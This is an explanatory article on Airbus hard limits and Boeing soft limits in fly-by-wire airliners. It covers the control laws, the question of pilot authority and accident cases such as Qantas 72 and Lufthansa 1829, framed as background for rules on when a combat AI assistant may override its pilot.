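# Hard and soft flight-envelope protection, MCAS, and when a combat AI assistant may act against its pilot

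## What flight-envelope protection is and what authority means

In flight-envelope protection, an aircraft's flight computers help keep it inside its flight envelope, the range of speed, angle of attack, load factor and attitude it was designed for. Airbus explains that outside that range, the pilot may lose control or the structure may be damaged. Airbus introduced full protection to airline service in 1988 with the A320, whose computers do not carry out pilot commands past set limits. Boeing's computer-controlled airliners warn the pilot and stiffen the controls at similar limits, but let the pilot exceed them.

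The two designs reflect a disagreement about whether the pilot or the software should have final authority over the aircraft. The disagreement became public when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a function called MCAS had repeatedly moved the tail against the pilots' inputs. Some fighters already take control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. An AI assistant in a crewed combat aircraft would need rules about when it may similarly act against its pilot. Such an assistant is software that uses learned models to advise the pilot, fly the aircraft or direct uncrewed ones.

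### Lift, stall and the edges of the envelope

A wing makes lift by meeting the air at an angle. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which is different from the angle of the nose above the horizon: an aircraft that is sinking with its nose level can have a large angle of attack. The FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a handbook chapter for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives lift as

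$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,V^2\,S\,C_L$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ the speed, $S$ the wing area and $C_L$ a coefficient that grows with the angle of attack. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift. A pilot who slows down has to raise the angle of attack to stay level.

This works only up to a critical angle, which is 20 degrees for the wing in the FAA's example. Beyond that angle, the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops rapidly, which is called a stall. For a given flap setting, the critical angle is the same at any weight or bank angle, so an aircraft can stall at any speed, and airspeed alone is a poor guide to how close it is to stalling.

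Load factor is lift divided by weight, measured in g. In a level turn the wing must both hold the aircraft up and turn it, which gives a load factor of $1/\cos\phi$ at bank angle $\phi$. This is 2 g at 60 degrees and 5.76 g at 80 degrees. Because lift rises with the square of speed, the stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight stalls at 100 knots if the pilot pulls 4 g.

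Pilots and engineers draw these facts as a graph of load factor against speed. For the light aircraft in the FAA's handbook, the wing can produce at most 1 g at 64 mph, 2 g at 92 mph and 4.4 g, the structure's limit, at 137 mph. Below 137 mph, a pilot who pulls too hard stalls the wing before overloading it, but above that speed the wing can produce enough lift to damage the aircraft. The right-hand edge of the graph is the maximum speed, here 225 mph. Flying faster than this is called overspeed, and it can damage the structure and make the aircraft hard to control.

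The design limit for airliners is 2.5 g, according to the Air Line Pilots Association's *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), a US pilots' union study comparing Airbus and Boeing designs. The envelope also narrows at high altitude, where the lowest and highest usable speeds lie close together in a region pilots used to call the "coffin corner". An aircraft can exceed its load limit without breaking, because US rules require the structure to carry one and a half times that load without failing, although parts of it may bend permanently. A pilot about to hit a mountain might willingly exceed the limit and bend a wing to avoid the crash.

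### Elevator and stabilizer

On most aircraft the weight acts ahead of the wing's lift, so the nose tends to drop. The horizontal tail prevents this by pushing down. NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing* compares the tail to an upside-down wing. Two parts of the tail set how hard it pushes.

The elevator is a hinged surface along the tail's rear edge. When the pilot pulls the column back, the elevator's rear edge goes up, the tail pushes down harder and the nose rises. Holding the elevator away from neutral takes constant force on the column, which is tiring, so aircraft have trim to relieve it. On small aircraft the trim is usually a small tab on the elevator. Most jet airliners instead pivot the entire horizontal stabilizer, the large surface that carries the elevator, according to the FAA's *Flight Controls*. On larger aircraft a motor does this by turning a jackscrew, a long threaded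 rod. The stabilizer moves slowly and stays where the motor leaves it.

The whole stabilizer is much larger than the elevator, so moving it one degree changes the tail's force more than moving the elevator one degree. Suppose that on a hypothetical aircraft, two degrees of elevator have the same effect as one degree of stabilizer, and the elevator reaches its stop at 20 degrees. Full elevator can then offset ten degrees of stabilizer. If the stabilizer is ten degrees too far towards nose-down, a pilot holding the column all the way back only cancels the error and cannot raise the nose. If it is twelve degrees too far, the nose goes down even with the column fully back.

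A milder version occurs in ordinary flying. A contributor to *Pitch Authority*, a thread on a pilots' forum, describes an airliner that abandons a landing at low speed with full flap. The stabilizer is set strongly nose-up for the approach, and the added thrust from engines under the wings raises the nose further. The pilot has to push hard on the column and run the trim forward at the same time, since the elevator alone may not be enough. Pushing harder on the column helps only while the elevator has travel left, so the remedy for a badly set stabilizer is to move the stabilizer itself.

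### Fly-by-wire, control laws and limits

In a mechanical control system, cables and rods connect the column to the elevator, sometimes with hydraulic help. Designers have few ways to keep a pilot from stalling such an aircraft. These include a stick shaker, which vibrates the column as a warning, and a stick pusher, which pushes it forward.

Fly-by-wire replaces the mechanical connection with an electrical one. The pilot moves a stick or column, a computer reads the movement, and the computer sends signals to the actuators that drive the control surfaces. The control law is the rule the computer uses to turn pilot inputs and sensor data into surface movements. It can be simple, as in Embraer's E-170 and E-190, which Niedermeier and Lambregts cite in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* as fly-by-wire aircraft that still handle in the classical way.

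Airbus went much further. Its pitch law derives from a quantity called C*:

$$C^* = \Delta n_z + \frac{V_{co}}{g}\,q$$

Here $\Delta n_z$ is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, $q$ is the rate at which the nose is rising or falling, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $V_{co}$ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots that sets the relative weight of the two terms. Airbus instead varies the weighting with airspeed. The stick position sets a demand for C*, and the computer moves the elevator until the measured value matches. With the stick centred, the demand is for no change, so the aircraft roughly holds its path.

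A conventional aircraft returns to its trimmed speed when the pilot lets go of the controls, and US certification rules require that behaviour. Under Airbus's C* law, the aircraft holds its path but its speed drifts unless the pilot or the automatic thrust control corrects it. Airbus therefore had to show equivalent safety by other means. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that the envelope protections provide it by restoring speed stability at the edges of the envelope, which makes them part of the case for certifying the basic control law. Boeing added a speed term to a similar law, so its aircraft still return to the trimmed speed.

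Once the stick sends the computer a demand instead of directly setting the elevator position, limits are easy to set. The computer compares the demand with a stored boundary before it moves the control surfaces. If the pilot demands 3 g and the boundary is 2.5 g, the designer can have the computer deliver only 2.5 g, or deliver 3 g but require the pilot to pull harder on the stick.

A hard limit is a boundary that the flight computers enforce whatever the pilot does with the controls. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the aircraft pitches up only as much as the limit allows.

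A soft limit is a boundary at which warnings appear and the controls get heavier. The pilot can still push through it, even if doing so stalls or overstresses the aircraft.

Both hard and soft protection depend on accurate sensor readings. The Air Line Pilots Association, citing a conversation with Boeing's director of flight test, describes cases in which lightning welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place and caused false stall warnings. A pilot can disregard a false warning, but a false reading is harder to deal with under a hard limit because the computer acts on it.

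### Who has final authority

Engineers use "authority" to mean how far, how fast and how often a system may move the controls, while in law it means the right to decide. Software can limit what a pilot can do with the controls without changing the pilot's legal authority.

In the United States, federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in part 91 as far as the emergency demands, and must send the regulator a written report if asked.

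These words are older than flight-control software. AIN (2018), an aviation news outlet, traces the need for a designated commander to the flying boats, which carried several crew members, and notes that the US rule has barely changed since the 1930s. A separate rule for airlines, section 121.533 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), gives the captain full control and authority "without limitation, over other crewmembers", which is authority over people. The emergency clause releases the pilot from regulations, but a control law is not a regulation, so it can still limit the aircraft to 2.5 g even if the pilot has the legal right to pull 3 g.

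Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether a pilot whose control is limited by software still has "full authority to do whatever is necessary" to avoid a collision or the ground. The Air Line Pilots Association prints his question next to the text of 91.3. Earlier, in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he wrote that hard limits put designers, "rather than pilots, in the position of ultimate command". He advised that, "without truly compelling reasons", designers should not stop pilots from exceeding normal limits, and he favoured soft limits.

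Billings's evidence against hard limits was a handful of cases. One crew of a modern wide-body had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid another aircraft. Several other pilots had exceeded the legal g limits, and nearly all of them recovered the aircraft, though with damage. The bank example counts against hard limits only if a designer would have set the limit below 50 degrees. The g cases are stronger evidence, but they leave out pilots who stalled or broke an aircraft when a hard limit would have prevented it. He conceded that such emergencies are so rare that data can hardly settle whether hard or soft limits are better.

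The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, takes authority to mean access to the most performance the aircraft can safely give, which does not include a right to endanger the structure. By that definition, a hard limit placed exactly at the true edge of the envelope would take nothing of value from the pilot. But a designer has to estimate where the edge is and what pilots will meet there. Airbus, for instance, built a monitor into the A300 that reset the system if the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second, on the assumption that no A300 ever would. One did during an upset, and the crew temporarily lost all their displays. The union therefore wanted an override even on well-designed protections.

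In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings's argument that nobody can hold air traffic controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority. If the same argument applies to pilots, either the pilot must have an effective override or the designer must accept responsibility for what happens at the limit of the envelope.

### Five questions to ask of any system

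Labels such as "hard" and "soft" leave out details that determine whether a pilot keeps real authority. The FAA observes that designers automate specific tasks rather than the whole aircraft, so these details need to be checked for each function. Five questions cover most of them.

1. What triggers it? The answer has to include the sensors, the thresholds and any other condition that must hold. At Warsaw in 1993 an A320 touched down on a wet runway and skimmed along the water. Its logic required weight on both main wheels before it would allow reverse thrust, and there was too little weight on them. By the time the wheels had settled, the aircraft could not stop on the runway that remained. This was ground-sensing logic and not an envelope limit, but a flight protection can go wrong in the same way.

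2. How much authority does it have? This covers how far and how fast it can move a surface, and also which surface, since a few degrees of stabilizer can outweigh a good deal of elevator. Billings held that control automation should have no power to stall the aircraft, overspeed it or fly it into the ground unless the pilot has expressly told it to, "and possibly not then".

3. Can it repeat? Because the stabilizer stays where the motor leaves it, small movements add up. With the round numbers used earlier, a system that trims three degrees nose-down each time beats full elevator on its fourth activation if nobody trims back. A safety analysis that considers only one activation would miss this.

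4. How does the pilot override it? On the Embraer EMB-145 a single button on the yoke disables the stick pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim together. The Canadair CRJ has a switch beside the captain's knee for its pusher. Some earlier aircraft had no such switch, and a crew with a faulty pusher had to haul back against it for as long as the fault lasted.

5. What is the pilot shown? Billings wanted pilots to be able to see what an automatic system was doing and to know what it was trying to achieve, and he insisted that control automation should never fail silently. He added that a pilot can recognise a malfunction only by knowing how the system behaves when it works. For a system that rarely acts, that knowledge has to come from manuals and training, well before the flight.

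## How Airbus hard limits work and how they have failed

An Airbus fly-by-wire airliner normally flies in normal law, the control law in which every hard limit is active. If sensors or computers fail, it can drop into alternate law, which keeps some of the limits, or direct law, which has none. Pilots have no switch to choose between these laws. On a Lufthansa flight in 2014, the computers pushed the nose down because two sensors had frozen, and the crew needed 55 minutes to find a way out of normal law.

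### What the sidestick asks for in normal law

An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, a short handle beside the seat. At most flying speeds, moving it in normal law mainly demands a load factor. Airways, an aviation magazine, notes that the aircraft otherwise holds 1 g and trims itself. A pull on the stick works like this:

1. The computer converts the stick position into a demanded load factor, say 1.8 g.
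2. It compares this demand with the limits that apply at that moment, and reduces it if necessary.
3. It moves the elevator until the aircraft's measured response matches the reduced demand.
4. It slowly moves the stabilizer in the same direction, so that the elevator can return towards neutral and the pilot does not have to trim.

The Air Line Pilots Association gives these limits for the A330-200, which its pilots flew at Airbus's test centre in Toulouse:

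| Quantity | Hard limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps retracted | +2.5 g to −1 g |
| Load factor, flaps extended | +2.0 g to 0 g |
| Pitch attitude | 30° nose-up to 15° nose-down |
| Bank angle | 67° |
| Speed with the stick fully forward | 16 knots above the maximum operating speed, or Mach 0.04 above the maximum operating Mach number |
| Angle of attack | A set margin below the stall |

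A pilot who steepens a turn while holding altitude reaches the load limit and the bank limit at almost the same moment, because a level turn at 67 degrees of bank needs 1/cos 67°, or 2.56 g.

The computer can enforce the load limit by capping the demand, but to enforce the speed limit it has to counteract the pilot's stick input. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the computer raises the nose just enough for the speed to settle at the value in the table. The A330's maximum operating Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) is 0.86, so the aircraft settles at about Mach 0.90 however long the pilot keeps pushing.

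What full back stick produces depends on the speed. Lift rises with the square of speed, so at speed $V$ the largest load factor the wing can give without passing its maximum permitted angle of attack is

$$n = \left(\frac{V}{V_{\alpha}}\right)^2$$

where $V_{\alpha}$ is the speed at which level flight already needs that maximum angle. This reaches 2.5 g when $V$ is 1.58 times $V_{\alpha}$. Suppose $V_{\alpha}$ is 120 knots with the flaps up. Below about 190 knots, the angle-of-attack limit then stops the pull first, and above that speed the load limit does. The pilot does not need to know which one applies, because full back stick gives whatever the tighter limit allows. When the association's pilots tried it at 145 knots with full flap, the A330 reached 1.44 g.

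A fixed load limit can waste some of the aircraft's strength. An A320 weighing 169,750 pounds and pulling 2.5 g has to carry a load of 424,375 pounds, and the required 50% margin raises that to 636,562 pounds. If the aircraft has burned fuel and weighs 130,000 pounds, it reaches that same load at 4.9 g. An Airbus engineering executive told the association that no analysis supported using 4.9 g, and the rules require only 3.8 g at any fuel load. But even 3.8 g could help in a dive, because the height lost in pulling out is roughly proportional to $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the load factor in g. A 3.8 g pull-out therefore loses a little over half as much height as one at 2.5 g. The association wanted a load limit that varied with weight, speed and balance, plus a button to remove it when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

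### Alpha protection, alpha max and alpha floor

Engineers write angle of attack as the Greek letter alpha, which gives the stall protections their names. The BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), written by Germany's air accident investigators, explains how they work on the A321. The computer holds two angles, AlphaProt and the larger AlphaMax, both below the stall. When a pilot is flying by hand and the measured angle reaches AlphaProt, the meaning of the stick changes: it now demands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. A released stick asks for AlphaProt and a fully pulled one asks for AlphaMax. If we assume a straight line between the two, the demand is

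$$\alpha_{\text{demand}} = \alpha_{\text{prot}} + s\,(\alpha_{\text{max}} - \alpha_{\text{prot}})$$

where $s$ runs from 0 with the stick released to 1 with it fully back. The computer moves the elevator until the measured angle equals the demand. If the measured angle is too high, it lowers the nose.

If the autopilot is flying, it stays engaged until the angle of attack is one degree above AlphaProt, then disconnects and the protection takes over. Once the protection is active, the computer will not trim the stabilizer further nose-up than it was when the protection activated. Both threshold angles shrink as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. Pilots see the corresponding speeds as bands on the airspeed scale, which rise towards the current speed as the angles shrink.

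Alpha floor acts on the engines. When the angle of attack gets too large, the automatic thrust system commands full power so the aircraft does not stay slow with its nose high. Airbus groups alpha floor with a low-energy warning that prompts pilots to add thrust themselves.

Together, these functions let a pilot who meets a sudden downdraught near the ground pull the stick all the way back and hold it there without judging how close the wing is to stalling. This works only if the measured angle of attack is correct.

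### Alternate law, direct law and the missing switch

Airbus says the normal-law protections survive any single system failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. In alternate law, the A320 keeps its load-factor limit but loses its hard stall protection, so a pilot who ignores the warnings can stall it. In direct law, the stick position sets the position of the control surfaces, still through electrical signals, and no protections remain. Automatic trim stops, so pilots have to move the stabilizer themselves. If all the flight computers fail, a mechanical backup lets the crew hold the aircraft roughly steady with the rudder and the trim wheel while they try to restore power.

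Removing limits after failures makes sense. If a computer has lost two of its three angle-of-attack sources, it cannot tell whether the last one is right, and enforcing a limit based on a wrong reading could be worse than having no limit. Dropping to alternate law leaves that judgement to the pilots. But the computer changes law only when it detects a failure, and in several of the cases below it missed or misread the fault.

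In 1999 the Air Line Pilots Association found "no approved or readily discernable method" for a pilot to override the A330's protections. Boeing's 777 has a guarded overhead switch that disconnects its main flight computers. The association thought Airbus might have had little choice about hard limits, because unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan suggested that rising stick forces work poorly as a warning on a stick that moves as little as Airbus's. That would explain why Airbus did not use soft limits, but not why it provided no switch, which would work with any kind of stick.

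Airbus argues that protections give pilots the aircraft's best performance and control authority with less risk of over-controlling, and it credits them with much of the fall in loss-of-control accidents. On this view, a switch to turn the protections off would mostly let frightened or mistaken pilots give up these benefits. Opponents argue that designers cannot foresee everything. For example, the F-16 fighter's designers gave it hard limits but failed to predict a deep stall, from which the limits then prevented recovery, so a pilot caught in one had to eject. Engineers later added a manual override.

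### Warsaw, 1993: the logic did not register the landing

While the A320 described earlier skimmed along the wet runway at Warsaw, its computers still registered it as airborne. The pilots tried to use the systems that slow an aircraft on the ground, but according to the Air Line Pilots Association, none of them, including reverse thrust, worked until the wheels had settled.

The lockout existed because deploying ground spoilers (panels that destroy the wing's lift) or reverse thrust in the air can cause a crash. Older airliners used a simple weight switch on the landing gear for the same reason, but their pilots could override it. Designers of later systems removed the override to prevent pilot error, and the association objects that they replaced pilot error with design error.

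Airbus later changed the logic so that weight on one wheel extends the speed brakes slightly, which presses the aircraft onto the runway until the other wheel also registers weight. This addresses the sequence at Warsaw. The official accident report had also recommended studying an emergency means of using spoilers and reverse thrust regardless of the logic. When the association wrote in 1999, the system still had no manual override.

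### Qantas 72, 2008: one faulty unit out of three

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet. One of the three units that supplied its flight computers with airspeed, angle of attack and other data began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the nose dropped sharply.

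The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators, traces the drop to how the computers handled conflicting angle-of-attack values. The computers compared three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two moved away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead of the current data. This worked well for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first arrived just as the stored value expired, and the computers could use it as valid data.

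So the computers responded to a false angle-of-attack reading by commanding the nose down, although the aircraft was in level flight and nobody in the cockpit had asked for a descent. The command lasted less than two seconds. The nose dropped to about 8.4 degrees below the horizon, the aircraft lost 650 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The false command ended by itself and the crew climbed back to 37,000 feet, but less than three minutes after the first drop the computers commanded a second, milder one. The crew could not rule out a third, so they diverted to Learmonth and landed.

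The faulty unit had apparently attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, and it marked the false air data as valid. The investigators never found what triggered this. They knew of three such episodes in over 128 million hours of operation, and of only one pitch-down caused by the algorithm's flaw in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That rate met the certification standard for a "hazardous" failure, a category less severe than "catastrophic". Airbus had missed the flaw in its reviews, safety assessment and testing in 1991 and 1992. After the accident, it gave crews a procedure for handling the faulty unit and redesigned the algorithm. The ATSB was satisfied that the same accident could not happen again.

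The ATSB's figures support Airbus's view that such failures are extremely rare, but they also show how little warning a crew may get. No pilot could have diagnosed the fault and used an override switch in the two seconds that a command lasted, so the switch would have helped only against the second drop.

### Lufthansa 1829, 2014: two frozen vanes outvoted the working one

A Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The A321 has three vanes that turn with the airflow to measure angle of attack. Eight minutes after take-off, as the aircraft passed about 19,500 feet in air at −35°C, two of the vanes froze in place at nearly the same angle, so the computers kept receiving a steady reading of 4.5 degrees.

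The frozen reading of 4.5 degrees did no harm at first because it was below AlphaProt. But AlphaProt was falling as the aircraft climbed and sped up. Near 31,000 feet the captain noticed the protection band rising unusually fast on the airspeed scale. The co-pilot reduced the climb to gain speed, then disconnected the autopilot and briefly eased the nose down. By then the aircraft was at Mach 0.675, where AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax 5.8. The frozen reading was 0.3 degrees above AlphaProt, so the protection became active as soon as the autopilot was off.

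The computers lowered the nose to bring the measured angle back down. The vanes were stuck, so the measured angle stayed at 4.5 degrees however far the nose dropped, and the computers kept lowering the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back over 15 seconds, but the nose still went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

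The formula given earlier shows roughly what was happening. To stop the nose from dropping, the pilot had to demand at least the 4.5 degrees that the computers were measuring. At Mach 0.675, this would have taken about a fifth of the stick's travel. As the aircraft sped up in the descent, both angles shrank and the pilot had to pull the stick further back. In level flight at Mach 0.79, the captain had to hold it two-thirds of the way back continuously. If AlphaMax itself had fallen below 4.5 degrees, no stick position would have been enough. Airbus later warned operators that this could happen.

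The computers compared the vanes with each other to find the one that disagreed, which was the one that still worked. About a minute after the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers rejected the third source of air data and kept the two that were wrong.

The crew's handbook had no procedure for the situation. They reset two computers without effect and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who had automatically received the readings from all three vanes. On the technicians' advice, the crew switched off the third air data unit, then switched it back on when nothing changed. The technicians then suspected that the first two vanes had frozen. They suggested switching off the first and second air data units, and a few minutes later suggested that switching off the second alone might be enough. The crew did so at 8:59, about 55 minutes after the upset began. The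 computers had already rejected the third unit, so they now had only one unit left to use and changed to alternate law. The captain no longer had to pull, automatic trim returned, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

Within five weeks, Airbus turned the crew's improvised solution into an official procedure, in which pilots switch off two of the three air data units to force alternate law. Europe's regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day. Pilots of these aircraft now have an approved way to remove the stall protection, but only indirectly and only for this fault. A later rule published by the US Department of Transportation required a new software standard for the A320 family's elevator and aileron computers that better detects blocked vanes, including several blocked at once.

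### US Airways 1549, 2009: the data were right

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. In its 2010 accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) credited the captain's early decision to start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. Its power kept the aircraft in normal law with its stall protection working, although alpha floor had no effect without engine thrust.

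The aircraft was flying slowly enough for alpha protection to become active in the last 150 feet. In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the stick fully back to raise the nose and soften the impact. Full back stick nominally commands AlphaMax, which was an angle of attack of 17.5 degrees in that configuration. The computers had accurate data, but the aircraft touched the water at between 13 and 14 degrees because the protection includes damping against slow swings in speed and height, which weakened the captain's command. The aircraft hit the water at a descent rate of about 12.5 feet per second, well over three times the rate assumed in its ditching certification, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage.

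Control did not return to the captain because there was no time. It is hard to judge how much he lost. A few more degrees might have given a gentler touchdown, but an unprotected aircraft could have stalled, and a stall at 50 feet would probably have killed people. The case is awkward for both sides of the argument because the protection let a pilot under extreme pressure pull as hard as he liked without stalling, but kept him below the limit it was supposed to let him reach.

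### The A320 elevator computers, 2025

The most recent case involves the computers that enforce the limits. Each A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) that share this work. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, records that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary text, reprinted in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

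SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, attributes the drop to an uncommanded elevator movement by the second ELAC. No source has linked the event to a flight-envelope limit. The autopilot stayed engaged and recovered the aircraft without the crew having to change the control law.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. It told operators to act at once, and European and US regulators issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace software standard L104 with the earlier L103+ before the affected aircraft could carry passengers again. According to SIDC, fewer than 100 aircraft were still grounded by 1 December. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft in the United States might need the change, which would take three hours' work per aircraft.

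The cause remains uncertain. The BEA's notice does not mention radiation and describes the event as "likely" occurring during a switchover from one ELAC to the other. Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data in one computer might make the other take over. Passengers who have sued JetBlue and Airbus allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The NTSB's investigation was still open in January 2026.

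EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, issued *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* in July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft and allows airlines to install newer standards that Airbus has approved. EASA still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue event. According to the directive, the fault could in the worst case move the elevator far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength, which is one of the outcomes the hard limits exist to prevent.

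## How Boeing soft limits work and how the pilot overrides them

The pilot of a Boeing 777 can stall it, overspeed it, bank it too steeply or pull too much g by using enough force on the controls. The later 787 follows the same approach. The 777, first delivered in 1995, was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner.

Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, calls soft limits "envelope protection" and hard limits "envelope limiting".

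### How trim speed creates a soft limit

A Boeing pilot flies with a column that moves forward and back, with a wheel on top for banking. Two of the soft limits depend on the trim speed, the speed to which the aircraft returns when the pilot lets go of the column. Niedermeier and Lambregts give Boeing's pitch law as

$$C^*U = C^* - K_V\,(V - V_{\text{ref}})$$

where $C^*$ is the mix of load factor and pitch rate described earlier, $V$ is the airspeed, $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the trim speed and $K_V$ sets how strongly a speed error counts. The column sets a demand for C*U. In steady level flight C* is zero, so the pilot has to hold a demand of $K_V(V_{\text{ref}} - V)$. This is zero at the trim speed. Ten knots below it, the pilot has to keep pulling, and twenty knots below it the demand is twice as large.

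The pilot normally removes this force with the trim switches on the wheel. On the 777 these switches select a new trim speed, whereas in most aircraft they move the stabilizer. The computers use the elevator to reach that speed, then move the stabilizer to relieve the elevator, as on an Airbus.

The stall and overspeed protections set a minimum and a maximum for $V_{\text{ref}}$. If the minimum is 150 knots, a pilot who wants to fly at 140 has to keep pulling, because the trim switches will not remove the force.

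### Stall protection

According to SmartCockpit, a pilot-training site, the 787's lowest trim speed at lower altitudes is roughly the minimum manoeuvring speed. The top of an amber band on the airspeed scale marks the minimum manoeuvring speed. To fly slower than the lowest trim speed, the pilot has to keep pulling with more than the normal force.

If the speed keeps falling, the first warning comes 30% of the way into the amber band, according to a description of Boeing's low-speed alerts published by the FAA (2022). The message AIRSPEED LOW appears, a caution light comes on and a beeper sounds. The automatic thrust control can also engage by itself 8 knots below its minimum speed, but not in every mode. After an Asiana 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco in 2013, the NTSB asked that Boeing's training manual include an explanation and demonstration of when this protection is missing.

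Close to the stall, the column force rises more steeply and the computers stop trimming the stabilizer automatically. Otherwise they could keep trimming nose-up to relieve the elevator, leaving the pilot less elevator travel to push the nose down again. The stick shaker also comes on, and at low speed or with the flaps out, a pitch limit indicator shows how far the nose can rise.

The pilot overrides all this by continuing to pull. The Air Line Pilots Association reported that stalling the 777 takes high forces and that the pilot gets plenty of warning first. Its flight-test programme included stalls, one in a 30-degree bank. Neither the association nor Bartley gives the force in pounds.

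The warnings also help a pilot who needs all the lift the wing can give. In Boeing's procedure for escaping terrain, the pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose to 20 degrees, or less if the stick shaker comes on intermittently. Unlike an Airbus pilot, who can hold the stick fully back, a 777 pilot has to find and hold the limit by hand. The association found this easier than in older aircraft, though it still takes some skill.

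### Overspeed protection

The highest trim speed is the aircraft's maximum operating speed. To go faster, the pilot has to keep pushing the column forward, with a force that Bartley describes as significantly increased. If the pilot eases off, the control law raises the nose and the aircraft slows down. Boeing's soft limits also come with visual and aural warnings.

The pilot overrides overspeed protection the same way as stall protection, by keeping force on the column. The 777's computers set no hard limit on speed, unlike the A330's, so a pilot who keeps pushing in a dive can continue to accelerate.

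### Bank-angle protection

When a 777 pilot rolls past a set bank angle, a motor called a backdrive actuator pushes the wheel back. To bank further, the pilot has to turn the wheel with more force than the motor applies. The same motor turns the wheel when the autopilot is flying, so pilots can see what the autopilot is doing.

Bartley gives neither the bank angle nor the force. In *Built-In Bank Angle Limits*, a thread on a pilots' forum, one pilot recalled that the force roughly doubled and a voice called out "Bank Angle", but that pilot had last flown the 777 about ten years earlier.

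The 777 and 787 share a pitch law but differ in roll. On the 777, the wheel controls the roll surfaces conventionally, without feedback from the aircraft's movement. On the 787, the wheel commands a roll rate and the computers then hold the bank angle, much as on an Airbus. Niedermeier and Lambregts say this leaves the pilot less correcting to do in gusts.

### No distinct warning at 2.5 g

In 1999, the Air Line Pilots Association found a gap in Boeing's design. The only sign that a 777 pilot had reached the design limit of 2.5 g was a heavier control column. Under some conditions of loading and balance, the aircraft could exceed 4 g, which is more than its structure is required to withstand.

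The column can also feel heavy for several reasons. Boeing's feel units make it heavier as airspeed rises, and it also gets heavier away from the trim speed and near the stall. A pilot pulling out of a fast dive may feel several of these effects at once and cannot tell from the force alone whether the wing has reached 2.5 g or 3.5 g, and airliners usually have no g meter. The association warned that fear of overstressing the structure can make a pilot of a conventional aircraft pull too late or too gently, and the same could happen in a 777 without a clear signal at the limit.

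The association suggested marking 2.5 g with a sound or a distinct change in feel. It also wanted an override button on Airbus aircraft. Ron Rogers, who chaired the association's committee, proposed putting the button on the sidestick and making it work in steps (Evans, 1999, *Safety in Avionics*). One press would raise the limit from 2.5 g to 3 g, and a second would raise it to 3.5 g. Unlike a 777 pilot, the pilot would then know roughly how much of the structural margin the manoeuvre could use.

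John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, objected that an extra half g could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one. He also said that pilots would need training on the button and that there were no data to base it on. His first objection applies only when the wing is already near its maximum angle of attack. If the button raised only the load limit and left the angle-of-attack limit in place, it could not cause that stall. The training objection is harder to answer, because airline pilots rarely experience close to 2.5 g.

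### The switch that disconnects the computers

A pilot can override a protection that is working as designed by applying enough force to the controls. If the primary flight computers are at fault, the 777's crew can turn off all three with a guarded switch on the overhead panel.

Four simpler units, called actuator control electronics, connect the pilots' controls to the control surfaces. In normal mode, these units send the positions of the column, wheel and pedals to the primary flight computers, which apply the control law and send back commands for the surfaces. With the switch off, the system is in direct mode, and the units ignore the primary computers and calculate the commands directly from those positions. The *Safety Investigation Report MH370 (9M-MRO)*, on the Malaysian 777 that disappeared in 2014, notes that two spoilers and the stabilizer also have mechanical control.

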